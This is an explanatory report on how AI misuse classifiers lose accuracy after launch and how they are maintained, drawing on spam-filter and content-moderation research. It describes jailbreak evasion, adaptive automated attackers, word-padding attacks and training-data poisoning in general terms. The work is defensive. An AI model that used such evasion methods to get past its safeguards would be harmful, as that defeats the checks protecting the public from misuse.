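# Keeping deployed AI misuse safeguards effective as attacks, models and usage change

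## What a misuse safeguard is and why it loses accuracy

A misuse safeguard is any measure that stops people from using an AI model to cause harm. Companies that offer large language models to the public, such as Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), use several at once. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, run separate classifiers alongside it, close abusive accounts and limit some abilities to customers whose identity and work they have checked. The most elaborate safeguards cover cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons.

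Misuse safeguards rely heavily on the safety classifier, an automated system smaller than the AI model it protects (the base model). The classifier reads requests or answers and flags those in a prohibited category. Like a spam filter, it learns from examples that its makers gathered before launch. After launch, attackers find new jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. The company replaces the base model, and ordinary users take up new kinds of work. Any of these changes can make the classifier less accurate even though nobody has altered it.

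### The path of one request

A safeguard can check a request before the base model produces anything and check the answer before the user receives it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a safety document for an image generator, describes the two checks separately. A monitor examines all text and images sent to the generator and stops the job if any of them breaks the rules. It then examines the finished picture and withholds it if it breaks the rules.

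The base model may also decline a request between the two checks, because its developer trained it to. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this refusal training as one of several layers. OpenAI switches the model to a stricter setting for accounts it considers higher risk. In cybersecurity, the model under that setting refuses most dual-use requests, those that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

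A classifier can check an answer while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the base model's internal activations instead of its text, scores every exchange. It needs almost no extra compute because the base model already produces those activations. When the probe's score passes a set level, a larger classifier reads the request and the answer together, because a disguised answer can look innocent on its own. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the larger classifier at 0.45. In a trial on live traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system marked 0.05% of queries for refusal.

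A safeguard can respond to a flagged request without refusing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a fallback in which, on most interfaces, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a milder option, in which the system adds instructions to the model's prompt to steer the reply away from harm.

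The exchange may be reviewed again after the user has left. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) points out that classifiers run on stored logs can be larger and slower than live ones because no user is waiting for the result. Such a review requires stored logs, and the blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that users of Fable 5 had to accept 30 days of data retention. Anthropic also summarises individual exchanges and then analyses the summaries, which can expose an account whose requests look harmful only in aggregate. The last step is action against the account, ranging from a warning to termination.

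Some customers get verified access, which means a company checks who they are and what they do, then loosens its safeguards for them.

### Scores, thresholds and rare events

A classifier produces a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which the system acts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the usual procedure as a formula. The operator takes a calibration set $C$ of harmless requests, computes the score $s(x)$ of each one, and decides what share $\alpha$ of them it can tolerate flagging by mistake. The threshold is then

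$$\tau_\alpha = Q_{1-\alpha}\big(\{s(x) : x \in C\}\big)$$

where $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile. With $\alpha = 0.01$, 99% of the harmless sample scores at or below $\tau$. The system flags any new request with $s(x) > \tau$. Cunningham and colleagues worked in much the same way while developing their classifiers, aiming for a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

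A harmless request that the safeguard blocks is a false positive, and a harmful one that it misses is a false negative. Raising the threshold for blocking reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK, a published jailbreak detector, on twelve families of attack. On the open model Llama-3, its average detection rate across the families was 74.2% when false positives were limited to 5%, and 17.4% when they were limited to 1%. On Llama-2, detection of one family jumped from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. These results come from research detectors on small models, and Anthropic reports false positive rates far below 1%. Still, any classifier has this trade-off if it scores some harmless requests higher than some harmful ones. An operator that worries more about misses than complaints can keep a safety margin by deliberately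 blocking some requests that are probably harmless, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.1.

The effect of a given error rate depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier blocks 95 of those. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, it also blocks about 5,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 2% of the requests it blocks are harmful.

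| False positive rate | Harmless requests blocked per day | Harmful requests blocked per day | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 50,000 | 95 | 0.2% |
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 95 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |

The table holds the catch at 95 in every row to show the effect of the false positive rate alone. In practice, a threshold strict enough to reach the bottom row's false positive rate would probably also lower the catch.

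People tend to look at the small error rate and forget how few harmful cases there are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits Stefan Axelsson with bringing the point to intrusion detection in 2000, and says the field still lacks a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of malicious computer commands, reports far more false alarms than expected. It recommends accepting them and having human analysts sift the alerts, since tightening the detector risks missing real attacks.

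That advice suits the review of logs, where a false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time, but not live blocking, where a false alarm denies a customer an answer. A two-stage design partly solves this. In the example, a probe that escalates 5.5% of traffic would pass 550,000 requests a day to the larger classifier, and the people who sent them would still get answers unless the combined score was also too high.

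The same arithmetic limits what anyone can learn from a published refusal rate. The service in the example refuses 0.051% of its traffic, and it would still refuse 0.050% if its classifier caught no harmful requests.

### Three kinds of drift

Drift is change after launch that makes a safeguard less accurate. Attack drift comes from new attacks, model drift from changes to the base model, and usage drift from changes in ordinary traffic.

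These names describe causes, but statisticians classify the same events by how the inputs $X$ (here a request, an answer or a set of activations) and the labels $Y$ (harmful or harmless) change. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives the standard definitions, which come from Moreno-Torres and colleagues (2012). In covariate shift, the mix of inputs $P(X)$ changes, while the chance $P(Y|X)$ that a given input is harmful stays the same. In prior probability shift, the class frequencies $P(Y)$ change, while the distribution of inputs within each class, $P(X|Y)$, stays the same. In concept shift, the relation between inputs and labels changes, for example when a request that used to count as harmless now counts as harmful. Terminology varies, and *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution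 of $X$ and $Y$.

Usage drift is mainly covariate shift. If a new coding product brings in many security engineers, the classifier has to judge far more harmless requests that resemble attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues measured how much a change in harmless traffic alone can raise the false positive rate, although they compared different datasets rather than traffic over time. They set MTK's threshold on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, allowing a false positive rate of up to 5%. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users, the same threshold flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the base model.

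A classifier can lose accuracy even when the correct label of every input stays the same. *Shift Happens* (2021) explains that covariate shift can hurt any classifier that is not Bayes-optimal, meaning one that does not make the best possible decision for every input. Real classifiers are not Bayes-optimal. They are most reliable on inputs that resemble their training data, so their accuracy can fall when new traffic contains fewer of those inputs.

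In attack drift, attackers deliberately change the inputs. A new jailbreak puts a familiar harmful request in an unfamiliar form, so the input changes but its correct label does not. If the technique then spreads on public forums, class frequencies change too. If the service above began to receive 1,000 harmful requests a day, with both error rates unchanged, it would miss 50 of them instead of 5, yet the share of its blocks that are correct would rise from 1.9% to 16%. An operator who watched only that share would wrongly conclude that the safeguard had improved.

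Model drift affects each type of classifier differently. One that reads text has to handle answers in a new style, and perhaps longer and more capable ones. Drift affects a probe more, because its inputs are the activations of one particular model, and a new model changes all of them at once. A new model can also cause concept shift, because a stronger model may provide uplift in reply to a question that an older model could answer only vaguely. Uplift is the help that a model gives an attacker beyond what other available tools give.

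Companies also change which labels are correct when they rewrite their rules. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic let all users search source code for vulnerabilities but kept blocking the same search in compiled programs, where attackers more often need it. *Shift Happens* says concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels, is hard to adapt to because how the relation has changed is unknown. A rewritten rule is easier to adapt to because the company knows what it changed and can generate new training examples to match.

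### Why the loss is hard to see

The logs don't distinguish a harmful request that the classifier missed from the millions of other requests it passed, and the attacker, who got an answer, has no reason to report it. Suppose that in the example a new jailbreak cuts the number of harmful requests caught each day from 95 to 60. Total blocks would fall from 5,095 to 5,060, but a daily count of that size varies by about 70 in either direction by chance, so the drop would not be noticeable on a chart of daily blocks. Detecting the loss requires a labeled sample of harmful requests, which are rare in ordinary traffic.

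Some harm does not appear in any single request. OpenAI warns that a user can cause harm by combining steps that its rules permit individually, spread over several sessions, accounts and tools. A safeguard can therefore fail even when its classifier judges each exchange correctly.

A count of blocked requests includes wrongful blocks but does not identify them. Users could report them but usually have little reason to, because rewording the question or switching to another product is quicker than filing a complaint. A fallback makes a report even less likely because the user still receives an answer. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes an early figure from Anthropic that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, but this figure does not separate justified fallbacks from mistaken ones in the remaining sessions.

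Attackers also choose their inputs after seeing how the defence responds, which does not happen in most other statistical problems. A model that forecasts electricity demand may go out of date, but customers do not study it to make it fail. One of Anthropic's tests for Fable 5.1 includes an automated attacker that adapts in this way. It may make up to 400 calls to the protected model, learns each time whether the safeguard blocked it, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A fixed list of old attacks does not adapt, so a safeguard can keep a perfect score on the list while its real protection falls. Researchers have measured such a decline in jailbreak detectors over ten months of attacks.

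### The five maintenance tasks

Keeping a safeguard accurate requires watching for drift, renewing red-team tests, handling reported jailbreaks, testing after model updates, and limiting wrongful refusals.

Live traffic has no labels, so developers have to create them to monitor for drift. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two earlier models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many the new classifiers would block. This finds false positives without waiting for users to complain. To find misuse that the classifiers missed, Anthropic searches its logs with slower classifiers and pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for working jailbreaks. Automated graders also make mistakes, and Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes human reviews that audit the automated systems.

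Red-teaming is attacking one's own system, or paying others to, in order to find its weaknesses. The tests become less informative as defences adapt to them. Fable 5.1's classifiers already flag everything in Anthropic's test of harmful cyber requests, so that test can no longer measure improvement or rank two good versions. For its automated attacker, Anthropic added seven tasks, removed two broken ones and installed a newer grader. OpenAI takes half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker model that it kept out of training, to check that the defence also works on attacks it wasn't trained on.

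Reports of jailbreaks come from paid testers, outside researchers and bounty programmes. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests. The company said it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days, but that design flaws would take weeks or months to fix.

After a model update, developers need to check for regressions, which are cases that the system handled correctly before the update but handles wrongly after it. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra by rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. In its 2025 report, Anthropic commits to reviewing its safeguards before it releases a substantially different model, puts an existing model into a new product, or offers a new form of access such as fine-tuning, in which customers train the model further.

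Developers can reduce wrongful refusals by retraining the classifier on harmless examples, changing the rules or letting verified users bypass the block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that one update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests.

The five jobs interfere with each other. When Anthropic retrained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Repairs can also weaken a detector against other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues added examples of one attack family to MTK's reference data. On Llama-3, this raised detection of that family from 0.2% to 100% but lowered average detection of the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same repair lowered detection of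 the targeted family, and average detection of the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Testing the repair only on Llama-3 and only against the reported attack would have missed all of these losses.

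## Email spam filters, 2002 to today

Spammers have been trying to get past email filters for more than twenty years, and researchers have measured how they defeat a filter, how well retraining restores it, and how an attacker can corrupt the retraining. The early filters are simple enough to work through by hand.

### Filtering by word counts

In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham described a filter that relies on word counts alone. He told Haskins in an interview that he had not invented the idea, but his version worked well and was easy to implement. He had first spent six months writing rules by hand. One, which looked for the word "click", caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his other mail. The last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate messages.

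The statistical filter starts from two collections of about 4,000 messages each, one of spam and one of legitimate mail. Suppose a word $w$ occurs $b$ times in $N_b$ spam messages and $g$ times in $N_g$ legitimate ones. Its spam probability is

$$p(w) = \frac{b/N_b}{b/N_b + 2g/N_g}$$

which Graham keeps between 0.01 and 0.99. The factor of 2 makes the filter lean towards letting mail through. A word that occurs 40 times in 4,000 spams and 5 times in 4,000 legitimate messages scores 0.80, and without that factor it would score 0.89.

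To judge a new message, the filter takes the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

$$P = \frac{\prod_i p_i}{\prod_i p_i + \prod_i (1-p_i)}$$

The filter treats a message as spam if $P$ exceeds 0.9. Statisticians call this kind of method naive Bayes because it applies Bayes' rule and naively assumes that words occur independently of each other.

Suppose a message has only three telling words, with these rounded spam probabilities from Graham's own mail: "madam" (0.99), "quality" (0.89) and "shortest" (0.05). The product of the probabilities is 0.0441 and the product of their complements is 0.0010, so $P$ is about 0.98 and the filter blocks the message. If the message also contains "perl", the name of a programming language, $P$ drops to 0.30 and the message gets through. "Perl" scored only 0.01 because Graham's friends often wrote about programming.

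One spam got past Graham's filter because it happened to contain the names of several programming languages and a friend's surname. The filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate mail, though Graham tested it only on his own messages. He expected it to keep working because it would learn spammers' new vocabulary as it arrived. He also wanted each user to have their own word probabilities, so that a spammer could not tune one message to pass everybody's filter.

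### Padding with innocent words

Large providers often trained one filter for everybody. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, built such a filter from 500,000 messages that volunteers at Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, had labeled as spam or legitimate. They then measured how many innocent words a spammer would have to add to defeat it. Naive Bayes can be written as a sum:

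$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid X)}{P(\text{legit}\mid X)} = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(X_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(X_i\mid \text{legit})}$$

Each word adds a fixed positive or negative weight to the email's score, regardless of the other words. A spammer can therefore leave the sales pitch untouched and append words with negative weights until the score falls below the threshold.

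Adding random dictionary words to a message made it look more like spam, because spammers had already used so many of them. Common English words helped, but a spammer needed roughly 900 to 1,900 of them to get half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter. With words common in news articles but rare in spam, 112 were enough. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) cites Lowd and Meek as showing that adding words fails when the spammer gets no feedback from the filter. That is true of random and common words, but not of words chosen for being rarer in spam than in news articles.

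A spammer who can send test messages and see which ones arrive needs even fewer words. Lowd and Meek tried two ways of using test messages to find these words, a quick search that accepts any helpful words and a longer one that looks for the most helpful. They also tested a maximum entropy filter, which sets its word weights by directly optimising how well they separate spam from legitimate mail.

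| Spammer's method | Words needed, naive Bayes | Test messages | Words needed, maximum entropy | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, best word list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Quick search | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Longer search | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than the other filter. But it gave some words very large weights, so nine well-chosen words could defeat it. An operator who compared the filters only on ordinary mail would have picked the one that was easier for an attacker with feedback to beat.

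Lowd and Meek argue that making the filter's answers slightly random does not help much, because the spammer can send more test messages and average out the noise. They found only frequent retraining effective. With padding from the longer search added to spam, the naive Bayes filter blocked 87% less of it and the maximum entropy filter blocked 99.9% less. They then retrained both filters with 5,000 extra messages in which the spam carried this padding, giving those messages extra weight. Both filters again blocked about as much spam as before the attack.

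The test conditions favoured retraining, because the padding in the retraining and test messages came from the same list of 1,000 words, and every retraining message was labelled from the start. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

### The contest as a game

A filter could also allow for the padding before it arrives. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled filtering as a game in which both sides have costs and rewards. Changing a spam message $x$ into $x'$ costs the spammer $W(x,x')$, and getting a message through is worth $\Delta U$. If $x^*$ is the cheapest altered version that the filter would pass, the spammer's best strategy is

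$$A(x) = \begin{cases} x^* & \text{if the filter blocks } x \text{ and } W(x,x^*) < \Delta U \\ x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The second line matters because spammers will not alter a message so much that it stops selling the product. A filter that knows this strategy can replace the probability of seeing $x'$ as spam with

$$P_A(x'\mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x\mid \text{spam})$$

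which adds up the probabilities of all the original spams that a spammer would have turned into $x'$. A message that only just passes the ordinary filter, and that a few added words could have produced from a typical spam, now looks suspicious.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 481 spams and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. They let the spammer add up to 20 words to each spam and counted a wrongly blocked message as ten times as bad as a missed spam. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the original spams and all 481 of the padded ones. The adjusted filter missed 93 padded spams and blocked no legitimate mail. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms instead, the adjusted filter missed 164 spams and naive Bayes missed 408.

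These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer doesn't know the filter has changed, assumptions Lowd and Meek call unrealistic. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides take further turns, the filter's performance swung between two levels without settling. Spammers overused certain innocent words until the filter counted them as signs of spam, then switched to other words and returned to the first set once it looked innocent again. An operator who drops old attacks from the training data risks the same cycle. Dritsoula (2017) still described finding the best classifier against an adaptive attacker with realistic aims as an open problem.

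### What makes live filtering hard

*"In vivo" spam filtering* (Fawcett, 2003) criticised researchers for treating spam as a fixed set of texts to sort. It listed five difficulties, including evasion and constant change in the share of mail that is spam. In one user's mail, that share ranged from 32% to 90% from day to day within a month.

This interacts with another difficulty on the list, which is that the two kinds of error do unequal and uncertain harm. Suppose that blocking a legitimate message is ten times as bad as letting a spam message through. Filter A misses 10% of spam and blocks 0.5% of legitimate mail, while filter B misses 2% and blocks 2%. The harm per 1,000 messages, measured in missed spam messages, is as follows.

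| Share of spam | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 66 | 142 |
| 90% | 95 | 38 |

Filter A is better on the first day and filter B on the second, although neither filter has changed. The ratio of ten is a guess. Fawcett argues that only the user knows how much losing a message matters, so users should be able to adjust the filter.

Spammers also disguise words, for instance by putting full stops or invisible code between the letters, so that people can still read them but a program that counts words does not find them. Fawcett expected developers to spend more of their effort on extracting useful features from such text and less on choosing the learning algorithm.

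Spam is also hard to filter because it covers many topics, each with its own timing. Fawcett charted word frequencies for every week of 2002. Some words, such as "free" and "click", recurred often. Words from a scam about Nigerian bank accounts surged in one week of the spring, and "christmas" surged at the end of the year. A filter that learns only from the last few months would have to learn the Christmas vocabulary again each December.

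### Retraining as the mail changes

In *A Comparison of Ensemble and Case-Base Maintenance Techniques for Handling Concept Drift*, Delany, Cunningham and Tsymbal (2006) examined, among other questions, how much old mail a spam filter should keep. They used two datasets of 10,000 emails, each covering about a year. The first 1,000 messages trained the filter, and the rest arrived in date order. Their own filter compared each new message with the three most similar stored examples. It added the messages it had misclassified to its store every day and reselected the words it used for comparison every month. *A Case-based Technique for Tracking Concept Drift in Spam Filtering* (Delany, 2005) had found that both kinds of update helped.

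The first competing method was an ensemble of up to ten filters, trained on different periods, that voted on each message. When a new filter was added, those that did badly on recent mail were removed. The second was a single filter retrained each month on a sliding window of 1,000 recent messages. The average error in the table is the mean of the false positive and false negative rates.

| Method | Average error, dataset 1 | False positives, dataset 1 | Average error, dataset 2 | False positives, dataset 2 |
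|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored examples plus daily mistakes | 5.6% | 8.0% | 6.1% | 7.2% |
| Ensemble | 7.0% | 12.7% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| Sliding window | 13.4% | 24.7% | 13.9% | 18.5% |

The difference between the first two methods was not statistically significant. The sliding window made about twice as many errors as either. It discarded old examples, but it also updated monthly while the best method updated daily, so the comparison does not show how many of the extra errors came from discarding old examples and how many came from updating less often.

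Delany and colleagues also tried requiring a stronger vote before calling a message spam. On the second dataset, this cut the ensemble's false positive rate to 0.6% but raised its average error to 19.2%, which means it missed about 38% of the spam. With the same kind of adjustment, the stored-example filter had a false positive rate of 2.3% and missed about 12% of the spam.

*Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes a filter for blog spam that detects when it may be getting worse and then retrains itself without human labels, an approach that researchers later tried on chatbot jailbreaks. The paper rejects the common practice of waiting for errors to rise before retraining, because by then users have already suffered from them. Retraining on a regular schedule also has a drawback, since somebody has to label the new messages. Email providers could get labels more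 easily, from their own users.

### Labels from users, and how attackers corrupt them

Graham proposed giving every mail program two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam. Messages deleted as spam would go into the spam collection, and everything else would go into the legitimate one. The "report spam" button in webmail works similarly. People press it because they want less spam, and the provider gets a steady supply of new labels for almost nothing.

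Lowd and Meek note that Hotmail's volunteers sometimes mislabeled messages, by accident or out of malice, and sometimes disagreed about what spam was. This happened so often that the raw error rates of Lowd and Meek's filters were not meaningful.

An attacker can corrupt a spam filter's training even if every user labels mail honestly. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed this in 2008 with SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. In their attack, the attacker sends messages full of words that are common in legitimate mail, and the recipient correctly reports them as spam. When the filter retrains, it raises the spam score of those words and starts blocking genuine mail. The attacker hopes the victim will get frustrated and turn the filter off.

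Each attack message contained 90,000 words taken from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. When these messages made up 1% of a 10,000-message training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack was larger than 1% suggests because the messages were so long. At 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as all the other training mail combined, so a limit on message length might have caught them.

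A narrower version of the attack is harder to notice. A company that wants a customer's spam filter to block a competitor's bid can send the customer spam containing the names of the competitor and its products. Nelson and colleagues tested this on only 20 target emails. With 300 attack messages, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in a target email changed how the filter classified it in 60% of cases.

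One proposed defence tests each message before training on it. The operator trains a small filter with and without the message, and discards the message if it makes the filter noticeably worse on a sample of known mail. In a small trial, this caught all the attack messages meant to disrupt filtering broadly and rejected none of 120 ordinary spams. It failed against a narrower attack that harms only a specific future email, because that email is not in the sample. Operators of any retrained classifier face the same limit when they test new training data on old cases.

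### Filters derived from captured spam generators

By the late 2000s most spam came from botnets, networks of hijacked computers that a spammer controls remotely. Spammers had moved to botnets because providers had learned to block the few open mail servers that spammers used before. In *Botnet Judo*, Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) ran the spammers' programs on isolated machines and built filters from the mail those programs tried to send. This avoided waiting for user reports, which can come only after a message has reached someone.

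The method works because each botnet fills in a template. Some text is the same in every copy, some is random characters, and some comes from a fixed list of phrases. The system compares the captured messages and finds the stretches of at least six characters that all of them share. It then works out whether each gap between those stretches holds random characters or an item from a list. The resulting pattern matches what the template can produce and very little else.

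About 1,000 messages, which a single busy machine sent in under a minute, were enough to derive a pattern that matched virtually all later spam from the same template and no legitimate mail. Help Net Security's *Using spam to beat spam* reports that the method caught 100% of the spam and was tested for false positives on more than a million genuine messages. For comparison, Pitsillidis and colleagues cite a study in which web addresses advertised by the Storm botnet took 18 minutes on average to reach a public blocklist.

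The patterns are precise because each covers so little, so a new template needs a new pattern. The method also assumes that a botnet uses only a few templates at a time. Even a minute may be too long, because a large botnet could send a very substantial campaign in that time, according to Michael O'Reirdan, who chaired an industry group against email abuse (quoted in Boing Boing's *Fighting spam with captured botnet hosts*, 2010).

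Gmail has more recently worked on the mangled text on Fawcett's list. A filter that counts whole words has no data on a new misspelling. RETVec, a text encoder that Google released in 2023, reads words character by character and gives a misspelt word nearly the same numerical representation as the correct one, so the filter can apply what it learned from the correct spelling. Google reported that switching Gmail's spam classifier to RETVec raised its detection rate by 38% and lowered its false positive rate by 19.4%. Both figures are relative to the previous classifier, whose error rates Google did not give. The encoder helps only against altered spelling, so it makes no difference when a spammer rewrites the message in new, correctly spelt words.

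### What carries over to AI misuse

A jailbreaker who rewords a request until it passes is doing what Lowd and Meek's spammer did with test messages. Limiting the number of attempts probably makes the attack harder but not impossible, since their spammer needed only 112 words even with no feedback. As with spam filters, it is dangerous to choose an AI misuse classifier by its accuracy on ordinary traffic, and the classifier needs to be retrained quickly.

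Email recipients report spam, which gives filters a supply of labels. A jailbreak has no separate recipient to report it, because the person who sends the prompt also receives the response. Graham's filter could treat every unreported message as legitimate, but an AI company that did the same would train its classifier to accept the jailbreaks it had missed.

A company could still add a button for reporting wrongful refusals, but attackers could use it too. Nelson and colleagues allowed their attacker to add only messages labeled as spam to the training data, and they note that an attacker who could get messages labeled as legitimate might do more, such as getting spam into the inbox. A report of a wrongful refusal also labels a request as legitimate, so a company would have to check these reports before training on them.

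Harmful requests are also scarce. Botnet Judo collected 1,000 examples of one template in under a minute. The service in the earlier example receives 100 harmful requests a day, so it would need ten days to collect 1,000, even if they all used the same technique and the company recognised every one. AI companies therefore must make most of their examples themselves, for instance by generating variations of a few observed jailbreaks. If attackers share an automated jailbreaking tool, a company can run it on its own systems, much as Pitsillidis and colleagues ran the bots, but this does not help against a person who invents a new approach by hand.

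Spammers also face limits that jailbreakers don't. A spam message has to persuade a human reader, which restricts how far the sender can disguise it, while a jailbreak only has to work on a model. Spam also has to make money. Graham put the best response rate at 15 per million messages and hoped good filters would lower it enough to make spamming unprofitable, even if some messages still arrived. Someone seeking help with a weapon may need only one good answer. The attacker's gain from evading detection, which Dalvi and colleagues call $\Delta U$, can be so large that the effort of disguising the request is no longer a deterrent. A filter that misses 5 spams in 1,000 keeps an inbox clean, but the same miss rate could be unacceptable for requests about biological weapons.

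## Content moderation on large platforms

A social network has to remove some posts that neither their authors nor their readers object to, so it cannot rely on user reports for labels as much as an email provider can. Large platforms have therefore had to work out which posts to label and how to estimate how many violations they miss. They also face organised attackers who change tactics quickly.

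### Attack and response at Facebook

In 2011, Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, described the software that checked every action on Facebook, about 25 billion a day. They divided the contest with an attacker into four phases, which repeat. During "attack", the company has not noticed the attack. During "detect", it has noticed and is building a response, for instance by training a classifier. During "defense", the response works and the attacker has not found out. During "mutate", the attacker has found out and is looking for a way around the response. The company tries to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two.

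One group of attackers sent phishing messages, which trick people into revealing their passwords. The messages had predictable subject lines, so Facebook could easily filter them. The phishers then disguised the text with punctuation, HTML tags and images, so Facebook turned to other signals, including spam reports and the sender's IP address, which identifies an internet connection. To keep going, the phishers needed botnets and networks of proxy servers, which cost more than rewording a message. Stein and colleagues advise choosing signals partly by how expensive they are for the attacker to change.

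They also put speed ahead of accuracy. In their view, a 2% false positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, is better than a 1% rate tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. The training data also become less relevant as the attack changes, and time spent perfecting one classifier delays the response to other attacks.

Facebook hid some of its countermeasures to make the defense phase last longer. Suspected phishers could still see the messages they had sent, but the intended victims could not. This misleads an attacker who sends test messages to find out what the filter blocks, as Lowd and Meek's spammer did. Waiting a week to close an offending account can also make it harder for the owner to tell which action led to the closure, but the account may do more harm in the meantime. An AI company cannot hide its countermeasures as easily, because a jailbreaker can see whether the answer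 is useful, but it can still withhold the reason for a refusal or wait before closing an account.

Facebook checked whether a rule still worked by not enforcing it for a small "holdout" group of users. If a classifier marked friend requests as unwanted, the company could see how often people in that group rejected them. Holdouts measure false positives directly, but they let suspected abuse through, which would be hard to justify for requests to an AI model about weapons.

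Facebook later automated more of this work. Xu, Li and colleagues (2021) built a classifier for abusive accounts that earlier detectors had missed. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes a system that uses reinforcement learning, a method that learns from the results of past choices, to choose how to respond to abuse. The system weighs the volume of abuse against the harm of blocking legitimate users. On Facebook and Instagram, it significantly reduced scraping, the automated copying of data from the sites, and its developers saw no negative effect on users.

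### Choosing which traffic to label

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described a classifier that OpenAI built to detect sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Some of this content was very rare. Hateful threats appeared in 0.017% of sampled user prompts, so a random sample of 10,000 prompts would contain about two.

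Public datasets were a poor substitute for OpenAI's own traffic in training a moderation classifier. Markov and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. A classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063 for self-harm on OpenAI's traffic. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.086, and adding 60,000 labeled examples from real traffic raised it to 0.621.

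OpenAI used active learning to find useful examples in that traffic, meaning that the current classifier helped choose what people labeled next. The company first drew a large random sample, masked personal information and scored every item. It then selected some items at random, some from those that scored above a threshold, and some from those that scored closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. It made the mix more varied, sent the items to human labelers and retrained the classifier on the labeled items.

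Markov and colleagues compared this method with purely random selection over three rounds. In each round they scored 500,000 items and labeled about 2,000. The last two columns show the expected number of examples per round, calculated from their percentages.

| Category | Random selection | Active learning | Examples per 2,000 labels, random | Examples per 2,000 labels, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
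| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 0.6 | 13 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 1.8 | 37 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 4.8 | 48 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 9.6 | 198 |

Across all eight categories, active learning found 10 to 22 times as many examples. Thirteen threats per round is still very few, so OpenAI also had a language model write examples for the rarest categories and sent them to labelers. Adding a large amount of synthetic text that nobody had labeled made the classifier worse.

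Two of the three selection methods depend on the current classifier's scores. If a new kind of abuse scores close to zero, only the third method, random sampling, can pick it up, and only in proportion to how common it is. Active learning therefore works best on abuse the classifier already partly recognises, and does little to uncover attacks it misses completely.

OpenAI has since added a different kind of classifier. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes reasoning models that take a written policy and the content as input for each decision, so changing the policy requires no retraining. OpenAI uses a similar internal model called Safety Reasoner. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers like the 2022 one first pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute.

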